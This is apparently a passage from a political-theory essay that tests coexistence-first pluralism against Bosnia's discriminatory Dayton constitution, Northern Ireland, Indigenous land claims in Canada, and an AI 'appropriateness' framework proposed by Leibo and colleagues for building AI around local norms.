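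Coexistence-first pluralists often lack a way to criticize a settlement without first agreeing on a full theory of justice. This reasoning offers them one, because they can ask whether a given exclusion still does anything for peace that a milder rule could not. The test does require some prior objection to exclusion, though a fairly modest one, since a theorist who cares only about peace has no reason to prefer the milder rule.

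Between 2014 and 2020 the Court ruled against Bosnia in four more cases of this kind. Azra Zornić won her case after refusing to declare herself anything but a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Pilav won in 2016, ten years after the Constitutional Court had told him, in effect, that the time was not right.

Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist from Sarajevo, then made a broader argument, objecting as a voter rather than a would-be candidate that he could not choose candidates regardless of their ethnicity or entity. In August 2023, a chamber of seven judges found discrimination by six votes to one. The government appealed to the Grand Chamber, which declared his case inadmissible in June 2025. It held, by 16 votes to 1 according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025), that he had abused the right to apply. He had made unfounded accusations against the Court's president,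 and after the government pointed out that a city council's website listed him as a Croat, he had the entry removed and sent the judges a printout showing it blank.

The Grand Chamber also held that Kovačević was not a victim of discrimination. He compared himself to voters in the Republika Srpska, but they cannot vote in the Federation either, and he had not shown how the rules harmed him in particular. The judges concluded that he wanted to change the constitutional system in general, which is not the purpose of an individual complaint. They added that they were not disregarding "the discriminatory nature" of the rules about who may stand for election, and regretted that Bosnia had still not carried out the earlier judgments.

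The narrower part of this reasoning is legally persuasive. Judge Darian Pavli, who agreed with the result, thought it enough that Kovačević had not shown any difference in treatment. Oddly, though, this means that a rule confining every voter's choice to ethnic candidates can escape this kind of challenge because it confines everybody. People barred from office can still challenge the system, and they keep winning, but five such victories have not changed it.

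Reactions in Bosnia followed the usual political divisions. The Republika Srpska's justice minister welcomed the ruling, according to SRNA's *Bukejlović*. FENA's *SDA* (2025) reported that the Party of Democratic Action, the largest Bosniak party, blamed rival parties for deferring to the main Croat party and to Croatia.

### Why nobody has changed the rules

A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives and the approval of the House of Peoples. The people whom the rules exclude therefore cannot change them without the consent of the House of Peoples, where they cannot sit. Rutherford values the fact that a modus vivendi can be revised, but at Dayton the parties with the most to lose from revision gained control over it.

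The closest attempt came in April 2006, with a package that American diplomats had promoted. It would have had parliament choose the Presidency and reduced the powers of the House of Peoples. It won 26 of 42 votes, two short of what it needed. Some opponents thought it gave Croats too little protection, and others thought it left the entities too strong. Parliament passed a first amendment in March 2009, on the status of the small district of Brčko, so the procedure can work when no group expects to lose much.

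Letting Jews and Roma run for office reopens a larger quarrel about who elects the Croat member of the Presidency. Voters in the Federation may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member, and Bosniaks there outnumber Croats by about three to one. Željko Komšić, whom Kovačević advised, has won the Croat seat four times with strong support from Bosniak areas. The main Croat party insists that any deal let Croats choose their own member. Parties that want a less ethnic state regard that demand as a continuation of the same discrimination. The ethnic labels matter less to Serb leaders, since a Serb majority would still fill the seat from the Republika Srpska, but they resist reforms that might strengthen the central state.

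The freezing claim needs some adjustment here. Politicians do warn that changing the rules would endanger peace, but fear is only part of what protects those rules. The leaders of each people also hold a veto, and they benefit from withholding consent until they get something in return. An article on Verfassungsblog uses the legal scholar Joseph Marko's phrase "ethnic cartel" for a system in which steady support for nationalist parties lets the largest party in each group control events.

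Outsiders have not broken the deadlock. The High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the peace, can impose laws but has no power over the state constitution. On election night in October 2022, High Representative Christian Schmidt enlarged the Federation's own House of Peoples but left the rules for state offices as they were. The European Union made equality for citizens, including compliance with the 2009 judgment, one of 14 priorities for membership talks. It agreed to open talks in March 2024 although Bosnia had not complied. A year later, the committee of governments that supervises the Court's judgments deplored 15 years of broken assurances. It had already noted that four general elections had been held under the discriminatory rules, and it warned that little time remained to change them before the next, due in October 2026. Bosnia had made none of the required amendments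 when the Grand Chamber ruled in June 2025.

### Is waiting safer?

Mijović makes the best case for patience. She agreed with the majority about the Presidency but dissented on the House of Peoples. She thought the distribution of posts had made peace possible, and that changing it might rekindle tensions that were still serious. She pointed to separate schooling for children of different groups, to more than 1.2 million people who had not returned to their homes, and to voters who felt safer under leaders from their own group. She also asked what other method would keep the balance and build trust, a question she thought the majority had not answered.

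This rests on the idea that peace has priority over justice. In *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, the philosopher Thomas Fossen (2017) distinguishes three arguments for that priority. The first is that peace is feasible and agreement on justice is not. Fossen replies that nobody can know in advance what is possible, and that suspecting failure is little reason not to try. The second is that no single conception of justice is valid for everyone, as Gray holds, or at least that it would be imprudent to act on one where people disagree deeply. The third is that pursuing justice endangers peace. This would support Mijović's position most, but Fossen finds that theorists of modus vivendi have done little to show that political order is as precarious as the argument requires.

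The first two arguments have little force in Bosnia. People can see that it is wrong to bar an ambassador from the Presidency because he is Jewish without sharing a theory of justice, and Bosnia's own constitution prohibits discrimination. But Bosnians have reason to take the argument from danger seriously. A modest chance of another war like the last one might well outweigh a large gain in equality.

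Fossen objects that modus vivendi theory treats conflict among groups as the problem and political authority as the solution, when the authorities are often part of the conflict. He cites Hosni Mubarak, who told Egyptians in 2011 to choose between chaos and stability while his own regime was attacking protesters. The comparison with Bosnia is imperfect, since its leaders won elections. Still, the politicians who warn that reform could break the country are often those who have the most power to break it. Sejdić and Finci, by contrast, sought to reopen the settlement peacefully by taking their complaint to a court.

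In *Realism Against Legitimacy*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg examines a similar argument about established democracies. Writers he calls moderation realists hold that saving liberal democracy matters more than any other political goal, and that any departure from present norms risks a dangerous escalation. Bagg grants the first point for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He argues that if opponents will undermine democracy regardless, restraint makes this easier for them. If present arrangements feed the tensions that people fear, preserving them postpones a crisis and may make it worse. He wants theorists to compare the likely results of the particular choices open to particular people, instead of treating the status quo as the safe option.

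His argument is not aimed at peace settlements, and the danger in Bosnia is worse than the ones he discusses, but his method is still useful for distinguishing between proposals that Mijović's warning groups together. Abolishing the vetoes would remove the protection for which each side stopped fighting. Adding a few seats for Others to the House of Peoples, without a veto of their own, would take almost nothing from anyone. The Federation's House of Peoples already reserves 11 of its 80 seats for them, and Mijović herself notes that minorities have a place in all the power-sharing arrangements at entity level. The Presidency is more difficult to change because it has only three seats and each people regards one as its own.

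Keeping the existing rules fully in force has not kept Bosnia calm, either. In February 2025 a court sentenced Milorad Dodik, then president of the Republika Srpska, to a year in prison for defying the High Representative. The entity's assembly responded with laws to keep the state's police and courts off its territory, which the Constitutional Court later annulled. In 2023 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner went further and argued that the failure to carry out the judgments of the Council's European Court of Human Rights had itself deepened ethnic divisions. That is plausible, but because Bosnia has never carried out the judgments, it is hard to prove the commissioner right or Mijović's fear wrong.

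### What happens after other wars

Comparisons across countries give defenders of the Dayton bargain considerable support. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last the more kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) a settlement shared. This may overstate the effect of power-sharing, since enemies who agree to share a lot may have been readier for peace to begin with. But governments also tend to share power where they most fear a war, which would lead studies to understate the effect. Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig argue in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022) that the second bias is larger, and that earlier studies had therefore underrated power-sharing.

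It is less clear that the constitutional text itself keeps the peace. Nils-Christian Bormann and colleagues, in *Power Sharing* (2019), combined worldwide data on formal rules with data on which ethnic groups actually took part in government. The rules reduced the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by bringing groups into power in practice. If so, their real share of power probably does more to keep Bosnian Serbs or Croats from fighting than the exclusion of everyone else does.

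Critics of power-sharing fear that it hardens the divisions it is meant to manage. Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild argued in *Sustainable Peace* (2005) that it can help end a war but later becomes an obstacle to stable democracy, because leaders whose posts depend on ethnic loyalty have a strong incentive to maintain that loyalty. Bosnia seems to fit their argument, but the wider evidence is more mixed. In *Diversity, Violence, and Recognition* (2020), Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii compared conflict-affected countries that named ethnic groups in their constitutions or peace settlements (about 40%) with those that did not. Countries that named groups later had less violence and more democratic politics on average, though this depended on which group held power. The war also contributed to Bosnia's divisions by sorting people by ethnicity before the constitution took effect.

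Political scientists call the situation of people outside the named groups "exclusion amid inclusion." This exclusion isn't inevitable. Kosovo, which had its own war a few years after Bosnia's, reserves 20 of the 120 seats in its assembly for minorities, including four for the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities. Burundi's 2005 constitution, written after a civil war that killed around 300,000 people, divides the National Assembly between Hutu and Tutsi and adds three members from the Twa, who are about 1% of the population. A few seats don't give such groups much power, but they do answer Mijović's question about the House of Peoples. Including more groups doesn't seem to weaken a settlement either. *Anchoring the Peace* (2012), Desirée Nilsson's study of 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004, found that the risk of peace failing was 64% lower when an agreement included civil society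 groups, such as churches and women's organizations, as well as the combatants. Some of that difference may arise because it is easier to include other groups when the conflict is easier to settle.

### A settlement that moved

Northern Ireland shows that power-sharing can improve the weaker side's position. Protestant unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, governed the region alone from 1921 to 1972, and Catholics suffered discrimination in housing, jobs and local elections. About 3,500 people died in the three decades of conflict before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Like Bosnia's constitution, the agreement gave the main communities a share of government and a veto over important decisions.

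Catholics in Northern Ireland have gained a great deal since the agreement. They made up about 8% of the police in 2001. For the next ten years the new police service had to recruit equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics, and by 2011 the Catholic share was about 30%. In 1992 the Catholic unemployment rate was 18%, twice the Protestant rate, and the gap has since nearly closed. The agreement is not the only cause of these gains, because a strong law against religious discrimination in employment dates from 1989. Northern Ireland's founders drew its border to secure a unionist majority, but in February 2024 Michelle O'Neill became its first Irish nationalist first minister.

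Several differences from Dayton help to explain this. More people had a say in Northern Ireland's agreement. The 1996 election that chose the negotiators gave two seats to each of the ten most successful parties, so the new Northern Ireland Women's Coalition got in with about 1% of the vote. In 1998, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement. Its most important term can also change, since Northern Ireland will leave the United Kingdom if a majority votes to join Ireland, so nobody has to renounce that aim for the sake of peace. No office is closed to people who belong to neither community. Naomi Long, who leads the cross-community Alliance Party, has been justice minister.

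Members of the assembly who register as neither unionist nor nationalist still count for less, because the most important votes require support from both blocs. The vetoes have also let one large party or another keep the government from functioning for long periods, most recently from 2022 to 2024. But the settlement does not seem to have locked people into their camps. In the Northern Ireland Life and Times survey, the share who called themselves neither unionist nor nationalist rose from 33% in 1998 to 50% in 2018, though it has fallen since Brexit revived the argument over the border.

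Bosnia could not simply have copied Northern Ireland's approach. Its war killed far more people in far less time, and Northern Ireland had two stable governments, in London and Dublin, that wanted the agreement to work. Allowing for those differences, Bosnia's record supports Dayton's defenders about 1995 and its critics about most of the time since. Stopping the war was worth a discriminatory constitution if the warring parties would accept nothing else, but that does not mean keeping every part of it has been worthwhile. Kosovo, Burundi and Bosnia's own Federation all suggest that the total exclusion of small groups was one of the easier parts to give up.

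Northern Ireland's experience is not evidence that patience helps groups like Bosnia's Jews, who number perhaps a thousand. Catholics were already about two-fifths of Northern Ireland's population in 1998, their numbers were growing, and they had parties that no government could ignore. By the 2021 census, people from a Catholic background outnumbered those from a Protestant one.

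## Recognition of Indigenous nations in Canada

At Dayton, each of the three armed parties could refuse to sign. Indigenous nations in Canada have had to bargain with a state that also decided which claims it would discuss and whose courts rule on the disputes. Postcolonial writers therefore extend the bargaining claim, arguing that the stronger side also sets the terms on which it recognizes the weaker side as a party.

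British Columbia is the best place to test the objection. In Ontario and on the Prairies, the Crown (the state in its legal capacity) made treaties with most Indigenous nations as settlers moved in. In British Columbia it made very few and treated nearly all the land as its own.

### How a nation makes a land claim

The Nisga'a, who live in the Nass Valley near Alaska, have pressed their land claim since the 1880s. As Hurley (1999) recounts in a research paper for Canada's Parliament, the provincial premier dismissed a delegation of their chiefs in 1887 and compared Indigenous people before contact to wild beasts. In 1927 Parliament made it illegal to accept payment from an Indigenous person for pursuing a land claim, so the Nisga'a could not hire a lawyer for theirs until the ban ended in 1951.

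Nisga'a leader Frank Calder took the nation's land claim to court in the late 1960s. He lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1973, but six of the seven judges agreed that the Nisga'a had held title to their land before colonization, and three of those six thought the nation still held it. Canadian law calls this Aboriginal title, a nation's collective right to land that it occupied before the Crown asserted sovereignty. The ruling left the federal government unsure who owned much of the country, and within months it offered to negotiate.

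Under the policy that followed, a nation without a treaty submits a claim with evidence that it has long used the land. If the federal government accepts the claim, it negotiates with the nation, and sometimes the province, over a list of topics, then an agreement in principle, and then a final text. The nation's members vote on the text and legislators enact it. At first the government would negotiate only six claims at a time, and only one per province. It also lent nations money for their side of the talks and recovered the loans from their settlements. It replaced the loans with grants in 2018 and later forgave the debts.

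The most disputed condition was surrender, which required a nation to give up whatever undefined rights it had to the land in exchange for the rights written into the agreement. In the first modern treaty, in 1975, the Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec surrendered all their claims, "whatever they may be." Governments argued that nobody could plan or invest while ownership was unclear. This is a reasonable concern, but surrender put the burden of resolving it on one side. Courts later found that Aboriginal title was worth more than anyone had supposed, and nations that had surrendered it could not benefit. The Cree had little choice, since Quebec was already building dams on their land. They won an injunction to stop the work, but an appeals court suspended it a week later, and every month of construction worsened their fallback, in Nash's terms.

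### What the Nisga'a agreed to

The Nisga'a Nation (2025) describes its treaty, which took effect on May 11, 2000, as the end of a "113-year journey." The Nisga'a had claimed almost 25,000 square kilometres and received about 2,000, which they own in fee simple, the fullest form of ordinary private ownership. The Nisga'a Nation's *Understanding the Treaty* also lists $196.1 million in 1999 dollars, an annual salmon allocation, shares of moose and other wildlife, and the power to make laws. Hurley puts the total cost to the two governments at $487.1 million, including the value of the land.

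Whether this was a good bargain depends on what it is compared with. The Nisga'a got about 8% of the territory they had claimed, but that was about 26 times the 76 square kilometres of reserves that the government had allotted them by 1924. Those reserves were what they would have kept if the talks had failed.

Nisga'a law prevails over federal and provincial law on matters such as language, culture and citizenship, while federal and provincial law prevails on public order and social services. The Nisga'a may set up a police service, but the provincial cabinet must approve the structure of its board and appoint the members. Some British Columbians worried that the treaty would create an independent fiefdom. The federal government assured them in *Lands & Access*, published by Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, that the land would remain fully Canadian and that general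 federal and provincial laws would still apply there.

The negotiators dropped the language of surrender, and the federal government's *Fact Sheet* on the treaty says the parties "modified" Nisga'a rights rather than extinguishing them. Hurley, writing for Parliament, reports that critics saw little difference between the two. The critics had a point, because the Nisga'a gave up any Aboriginal right that the treaty does not list, along with all claims over what governments had done to their rights in the past. The treaty is a "full and final settlement," and most amendments need the consent of all three parties.

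Of the eligible Nisga'a voters, 61% voted for the treaty and 23% against. Many opponents thought their negotiators had conceded too much land. The vote was a far better test of acceptance than any Bosnians were given, but the neighboring Gitanyow, who say that some of the land was theirs, had no vote. They went to court before the treaty was final, and in 1999 a judge held that governments that had begun treaty talks with the Gitanyow had to negotiate in good faith. The treaty formally leaves other nations' rights intact.

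### Coulthard's argument against recognition

Coulthard argues in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) that treaties of this kind continue colonial rule by gentler means. He defines colonial rule as a stable hierarchy through which a state keeps taking Indigenous people's land and their authority to govern themselves. Canada did this openly for most of its history, for example by putting Indigenous children in residential schools meant to erase their cultures. In 1969 the government proposed to abolish the separate legal status of First Nations, who resisted so strongly that it shelved the plan in 1971. Since then, Coulthard argues, it has pursued the same end by offering land settlements, self-government and economic development.

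He aims this argument at the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so a society that reflects back a demeaning picture of a group harms its members. Taylor concludes that Canada should recognize Indigenous nations as distinct and give them some autonomy. He adapts the idea from Hegel's story of a master and a slave. The master wants recognition, but it is worth little to him when it comes from someone he sees as a dependent. The slave discovers his independence through his work. The story suggests that neither can be fully free until they recognize each other as equals.

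Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who later joined Algeria's war of independence, replied in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that real colonial masters want their slaves' work and do not need their esteem. Coulthard extends the argument to Canada, where the state mainly wants land. Because the state can get land without Indigenous nations' good opinion, nothing in the relationship pushes it toward equality, and it can choose which of their claims to recognize. He cites the Supreme Court of Canada's 1997 *Delgamuukw* judgment, under which governments may infringe Aboriginal title for purposes that include mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and settlement. On this evidence, the state accommodates Indigenous cultures but keeps final authority over land.

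Fanon also argued that colonized people can become attached to the recognition their rulers offer. If freedom comes as a gift, they may adopt the values of the people who gave it. Coulthard finds a similar argument in the work of the Mohawk scholar Taiaiake Alfred, who thinks decades of pursuing rights through Canadian law have produced Indigenous citizens who define themselves by their relation to the state. Alfred adds that economic development has created a business class that values profit above older obligations to the land.

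The argument about power is convincing as an account of the Nisga'a treaty, but the argument about desire is harder to assess. Like Williams's critical theory principle, it is difficult to test, because nobody can observe what the Nisga'a would have wanted without colonial rule. Their vote can also be explained more simply, since people who dislike an offer may still take it when the alternative is another generation on small reserves. If they had learned to want only what was on offer, one would expect them not to ask for more when their bargaining position improved, but several nations have since asked for much more.

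Coulthard could reply by pointing to the Nass Valley today. The Nisga'a government is developing a gas export terminal, Ksi Lisims LNG, with two energy companies, and Canada and British Columbia approved it in September 2025. He might see this as a sign that the Nisga'a have absorbed the priorities of the economy that dispossessed them. But they might equally be deciding for themselves how to use their land and earn a living from it. A critic who assumes the first explanation without asking the Nisga'a is open to the complaint that al-Hibri made against Okin.

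Coulthard wants Indigenous people to put less effort into winning recognition from the state and more into direct action and reviving their own laws and ways of living on the land. He also quotes a 1975 declaration by his own people, the Dene, which insisted on self-determination while acknowledging "realities we are forced to submit to," including Canada itself. This is about as clear a statement of grudging acceptance as a theorist of modus vivendi could find, but the Dene plainly did not regard the matter as closed.

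### Constitutions as continuing negotiations

The Canadian political theorist James Tully is more hopeful about negotiation. His *Constitutionalism in an age of cultural diversity* (1995) describes constitutions as "chains of continual intercultural negotiations and agreements" rather than contracts that founders fixed once. He thinks three conventions should govern these negotiations: the parties recognize each other as peoples with their own standing, each keeps its laws and customs unless it agrees to change them, and nobody alters the terms without the consent of those affected. Each party should be able to speak in its own terms, and the others have a duty to listen.

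In 1993, Canada and the Haida Nation agreed to jointly manage part of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia, as a protected area. The agreement sets out their rival claims in parallel. The Haida regard the area as theirs under Haida law, and Canada regards it as Crown land. Neither had to give up its view, and a board with equal numbers from each side has managed the area since. This is a strong example of what Gray means by common institutions among people who disagree about justice.

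Tully's conventions give coexistence-first pluralism a standard it often lacks for criticizing a peaceful arrangement. British Columbia was orderly for much of the century in which it refused to discuss title, but it had neither recognized the Indigenous nations nor obtained their consent. Tully acknowledges that constitutional practice often violates the conventions. Coulthard's argument explains these violations, since a state that already holds the land loses little by ignoring its duty to listen.

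The history of surrender gives each of them some support. In 1995 a royal commission on Indigenous peoples recommended that Canada stop requiring surrender and treat modern treaties as instruments of coexistence. In 2019 the federal government, British Columbia and the First Nations Summit, which represents nations in treaty talks, adopted a policy under which treaties no longer have to extinguish rights and the parties can revise treaties over time. The parties therefore changed the rules of negotiation by negotiating, as Tully would expect, but only 24 years after the commission's advice. By then many nations had spent decades in talks under the old rules. In its first thirty years, the province's formal treaty process brought just three treaties into force.

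Agonists have a different worry about compromise. Mouffe sees every consensus as a form of power, and she suspects that compromises hide the division between winners and losers and drain politics of passion. Westphal replies in *Agonistic Compromise* that a compromise can serve agonistic democracy if people treat it as a stage in a conflict that remains visible. Where political conditions are bad, she thinks, opponents may do better to refuse concessions and keep competing. In *Institutions of modus vivendi politics*, Westphal (2019) also proposes testing institutions by whether they reflect the range of views on a dispute and whether the people subject to them accept them.

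By agonist standards, the Haida agreement of 1993 is better than the Nisga'a treaty because it keeps the dispute over ownership visible, whereas the Nisga'a had to declare theirs settled. But agonists may underrate what a weaker party gains from settled terms. Canada's constitution protects treaty rights, so a hostile government cannot simply repeal them. The Nisga'a had lived for over a century under laws that others could change at will. Giving up some claims for constitutional protection was a sensible trade, even if they should not have had to give up so many.

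Mouffe's theory also fits this conflict poorly, because it assumes that adversaries belong to one political community. Many Indigenous nations dispute that they belong to Canada's political community or that its parliament has authority over them. Coulthard criticizes the American philosopher Nancy Fraser for taking the existing state as the framework for her account of justice, and the same criticism applies to Mouffe.

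### Title in the courts

For forty years after Calder's case, no Canadian court declared that an Indigenous nation held title to a specific piece of land. The Tsilhqot'in, a nation of about 3,000 people in the interior of British Columbia, won such a declaration in June 2014. Their dispute began in 1983, when the province licensed a company to log in their territory. In 1992 they blockaded a bridge until the premier promised to allow no logging without their consent. Talks then failed, and they went to court, where the trial took 339 days.

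The province argued that a people who moved with the seasons could own only the particular sites they had used intensively, such as fishing spots. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and declared that the Tsilhqot'in held title to more than 1,700 square kilometres. They may decide how to use this land and keep the profits from it. A government that wants to use the land must get their consent or show that a compelling public purpose justifies overriding them. The judges warned that governments might have to cancel a project begun without consent if a nation later proved its title.

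Coulthard's book came out in the same year, and the judgment supports him on one point. The judges assumed that the Crown had acquired underlying title to the whole province by asserting sovereignty, and they let it keep a power to override Aboriginal title. But they also gave a nation control over a large area despite the province's opposition, so it is hard to say that the judgment left the state's authority over land untouched. The Tsilhqot'in also did not have to surrender any claim to the rest of their territory.

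They had not claimed privately owned land. The Cowichan, a nation based on Vancouver Island, sought title to the site of an old summer village in what is now Richmond, a city next to Vancouver. Colonial officials had sold the land to settlers. According to Gowling WLG's *Aboriginal title in Metro Vancouver*, the claim covered about 1,846 acres and the trial lasted 513 days, probably the longest in Canadian history. In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, decided in August 2025, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court found that the Cowichan held title to about 732 acres.

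Some of this land is privately owned. According to OKT Law's *The historic Cowichan decision* (2025), no Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title over such land before. Young held that the federal government's and the city's titles in the area were mostly "defective and invalid," but delayed that part of her order for 18 months. She left the private titles in place and told the province to negotiate with the Cowichan about them. The Turtle Island News' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026) reports that the Cowichan had never asked the court to invalidate private titles.

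The ruling still alarmed many people. Richmond's mayor wrote to owners in the area that it might compromise the validity of their ownership. The province, the federal government and the city appealed. So did two other First Nations, the Musqueam and the Tsawwassen, who claim rights in the same area and had opposed the Cowichan at trial. In December 2025 the New Brunswick Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in a case about timber companies' land, holding that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over private property, as Osler's *Aboriginal title and private property* explains.

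Montrose Properties, the largest private owner in the Richmond title area, asked Young to reopen the trial, saying it had been unfairly left out. This is a voice claim by a powerful party, and it deserves an answer on the merits, because a ruling on land title can affect an owner's ability to sell the land or borrow against it even if it leaves the deed unchanged. According to Gupta (2026), in *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title case*, Young refused the request in June 2026 as an "abuse of process," and a First Nation chief said the company had waited too long. Montrose still owns its roughly 120 hectares of industrial land, whereas the families whose village stood there lost their land without a hearing.

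The backlash also affected legislation. In 2019 British Columbia passed an act committing it to align its laws with the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled for the Gitxaala Nation that the act had immediate legal force and that the system for registering mining claims was inconsistent with the Declaration. Premier David Eby, whose party had passed the act, responded that he would amend it. The case has gone to the Supreme Court of Canada, where the many participants include a mineral exploration association and the Nisga'a Nation. In October 2026 the Court also agreed to hear a claim to part of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island (The Canadian Press, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation’s Nootka Island claim*, 2026).

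Coulthard predicts that the state will recognize Indigenous rights only as long as they do not threaten the underlying legal and economic order. The Cowichan ruling comes closer to threatening that order than any earlier ruling, because it concerns private property in a major city. He would expect the appeals and the premier's change of mind. If the higher courts uphold the ruling, his prediction will look too strong. If they limit Aboriginal title to land that nobody else has bought, a government that sold a nation's land early enough will have prevented the nation from reclaiming it.

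### What protest added

Litigation is slow and expensive, and a nation can lose. Protest has sometimes moved governments faster. In 1990 Mohawks at Kanesatake, near Montreal, put up barricades to keep the town of Oka from extending a golf course onto land that included a burial ground. The standoff with police and soldiers lasted 78 days, and a police officer died. The federal government bought the disputed land to stop the development, and then set up the royal commission that later advised it to stop requiring nations to surrender their land rights in treaties. The government has still not resolved the Mohawks' claim to the land. Idle No More, a movement that began in late 2012 against a federal law weakening environmental protections, brought thousands of people into the streets but did not stop the law.

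Protest has helped Indigenous nations most where it improved their position in later talks. In the early 1990s the Cree of northern Quebec campaigned in New York State against buying power from a second set of dams on their land. New York canceled its contract in 1992, and Quebec shelved the project two years later. When the province wanted to build elsewhere on Cree land, it had to make a better offer than it had in 1975. Under a 2002 agreement, it promised the Cree about $3.5 billion over fifty years. In return, they accepted a new hydroelectric project and dropped several lawsuits. The Cree had surrendered their title long before, so their gains came from their ability to obstruct Quebec's projects and put pressure on its customers.

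The Haida used protest, litigation and negotiation. In 1985 they blocked logging roads on Lyell Island, and police arrested 72 people, including elders. The protests led to the protected area they now run with Canada. In 2002 they sued for title to all of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago of about 10,000 square kilometres, and after the Tsilhqot'in judgment the province had good reason to fear they would win. In April 2024 British Columbia recognized Haida title to the whole archipelago in an agreement that required no surrender. The Haida in turn agreed to honor existing private titles. Canada signed a similar agreement in February 2025.

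The Haida therefore obtained recognition of their title to the whole of their islands, whereas 24 years earlier the Nisga'a had settled for a twelfth of their claim. Westphal's advice that it can be better to refuse concessions looks sound for the Haida. But they were better able to wait than many nations are, because no other nation claims the islands and private owners hold only a few percent of the land. The Cowichan have a court judgment in their favor, but they can expect a much harder negotiation because warehouses stand on the site of their village and two neighboring nations dispute their claim.

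## A proposal to build AI around local norms

Canada and the Haida Nation have run a protected area together since 1993 without agreeing on who owns it. Some AI researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind but writing for themselves, want AI systems to help people live together on a similar basis. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object that their field usually asks how to align AI with human values, as though people shared a single set. They would rather ask, "How can we live together?" They call their answer the appropriateness framework because an AI system built on it would try to behave as each setting requires instead of following one ethical code everywhere.

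Leibo and colleagues apply coexistence-first pluralism to software. They treat stable coexistence as a precondition for human flourishing and cite Mouffe on how societies hold together despite lasting disagreement. If the entrenchment objection is sound, it should apply to their proposal too. Software could make the problem worse, since one assistant can repeat a local custom in thousands of conversations a day.

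### Doing without agreement

Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of values. Their main example of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for AI that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI with this goal would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together".

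They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Replacing that postulate can give a consistent geometry that suits a sphere instead of a plane. In the same way, they argue, researchers can drop convergence and build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent. They think the evidence favors doing so, because some disagreements seem to survive education, information, time to think and even freedom from domination.

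The last item on that list is doubtful. Nobody has observed a large society without domination, so nobody knows which disagreements would remain in one. A landlord who refuses tenants from a lower caste disagrees with them about caste, but he also benefits from his view. Much of what looks like disagreement over values may be a conflict of interests. Leibo and colleagues accept elsewhere in the essay that disagreements arise from people's different positions in society.

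Leibo and colleagues also hold that norms shape what people want. When they posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one of them told a reader that in their theory "social conventions, norms, and institutions" cause personal values. If so, a norm can produce the acceptance that its defenders cite in its favor. Williams's critical theory principle would discount much of that acceptance, so local approval is a weak guide for an AI system wherever the norm favors the people who enforce it.

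### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory behind the essay at much greater length. It defines a sanction as any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, from gossip to a prison sentence. It calls a behavior normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions among a large group of strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern is conventional if people keep it up because of precedent. Sanctions also teach people who only hear about them. A landlord who hears his neighbors condemn another landlord for renting to Dalits, members of castes that others once treated as "untouchable," learns the rule without anyone scolding him.

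This definition doesn't require a norm to be good, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate, and they cite research showing that women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work, partly because others ask them more often.

The definition also allows opposite behaviors to be normative at the same time, because a behavior needs the support of only one such pattern. If one group in a town shuns landlords who rent to Dalits and another group shuns landlords who refuse, both renting and refusing are normative there. The definition describes this conflict accurately, but an AI system that helps people find homes still has to act on one norm or the other.

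Norms can be useful to a group even when they prohibit something harmless. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting their poor health to the berry. They became better at avoiding it when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished whoever ate it. When the experimenters also made a harmless berry taboo, the agents' overall returns rose further because they had more practice at enforcing rules. Köster and colleagues conclude that apparently pointless rules can help a group learn to enforce and follow rules in general.

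The simulation does not support the claim that a society should leave its arbitrary customs alone because they teach people to respect the useful ones, though a defender of caste rules might infer this. The taboo on the harmless berry applied to every agent, whereas nearly all the harm from a custom of refusing Dalits falls on one group, and a measure of overall returns can hide this. The experimenters also chose the taboos, so the agents never had to decide whose interests a rule would serve.

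Leibo and colleagues believe that people generally cannot tell their important rules from their silly ones, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. That is plausible for people who can follow a rule with little burden. People heavily burdened by a rule have more reason to ask what it is for, and a designer who wants to know which local norms do harm could start by asking them.

### A housing assistant in an unequal town

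In the 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. Contextual grounding means giving AI systems information about the place, the people and their customs. Community customization lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within "broader societal constraints." Continual adaptation means that systems keep learning from feedback, with people's approval and disapproval as the "universal interface." Polycentric governance, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, divides decisions among overlapping authorities, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

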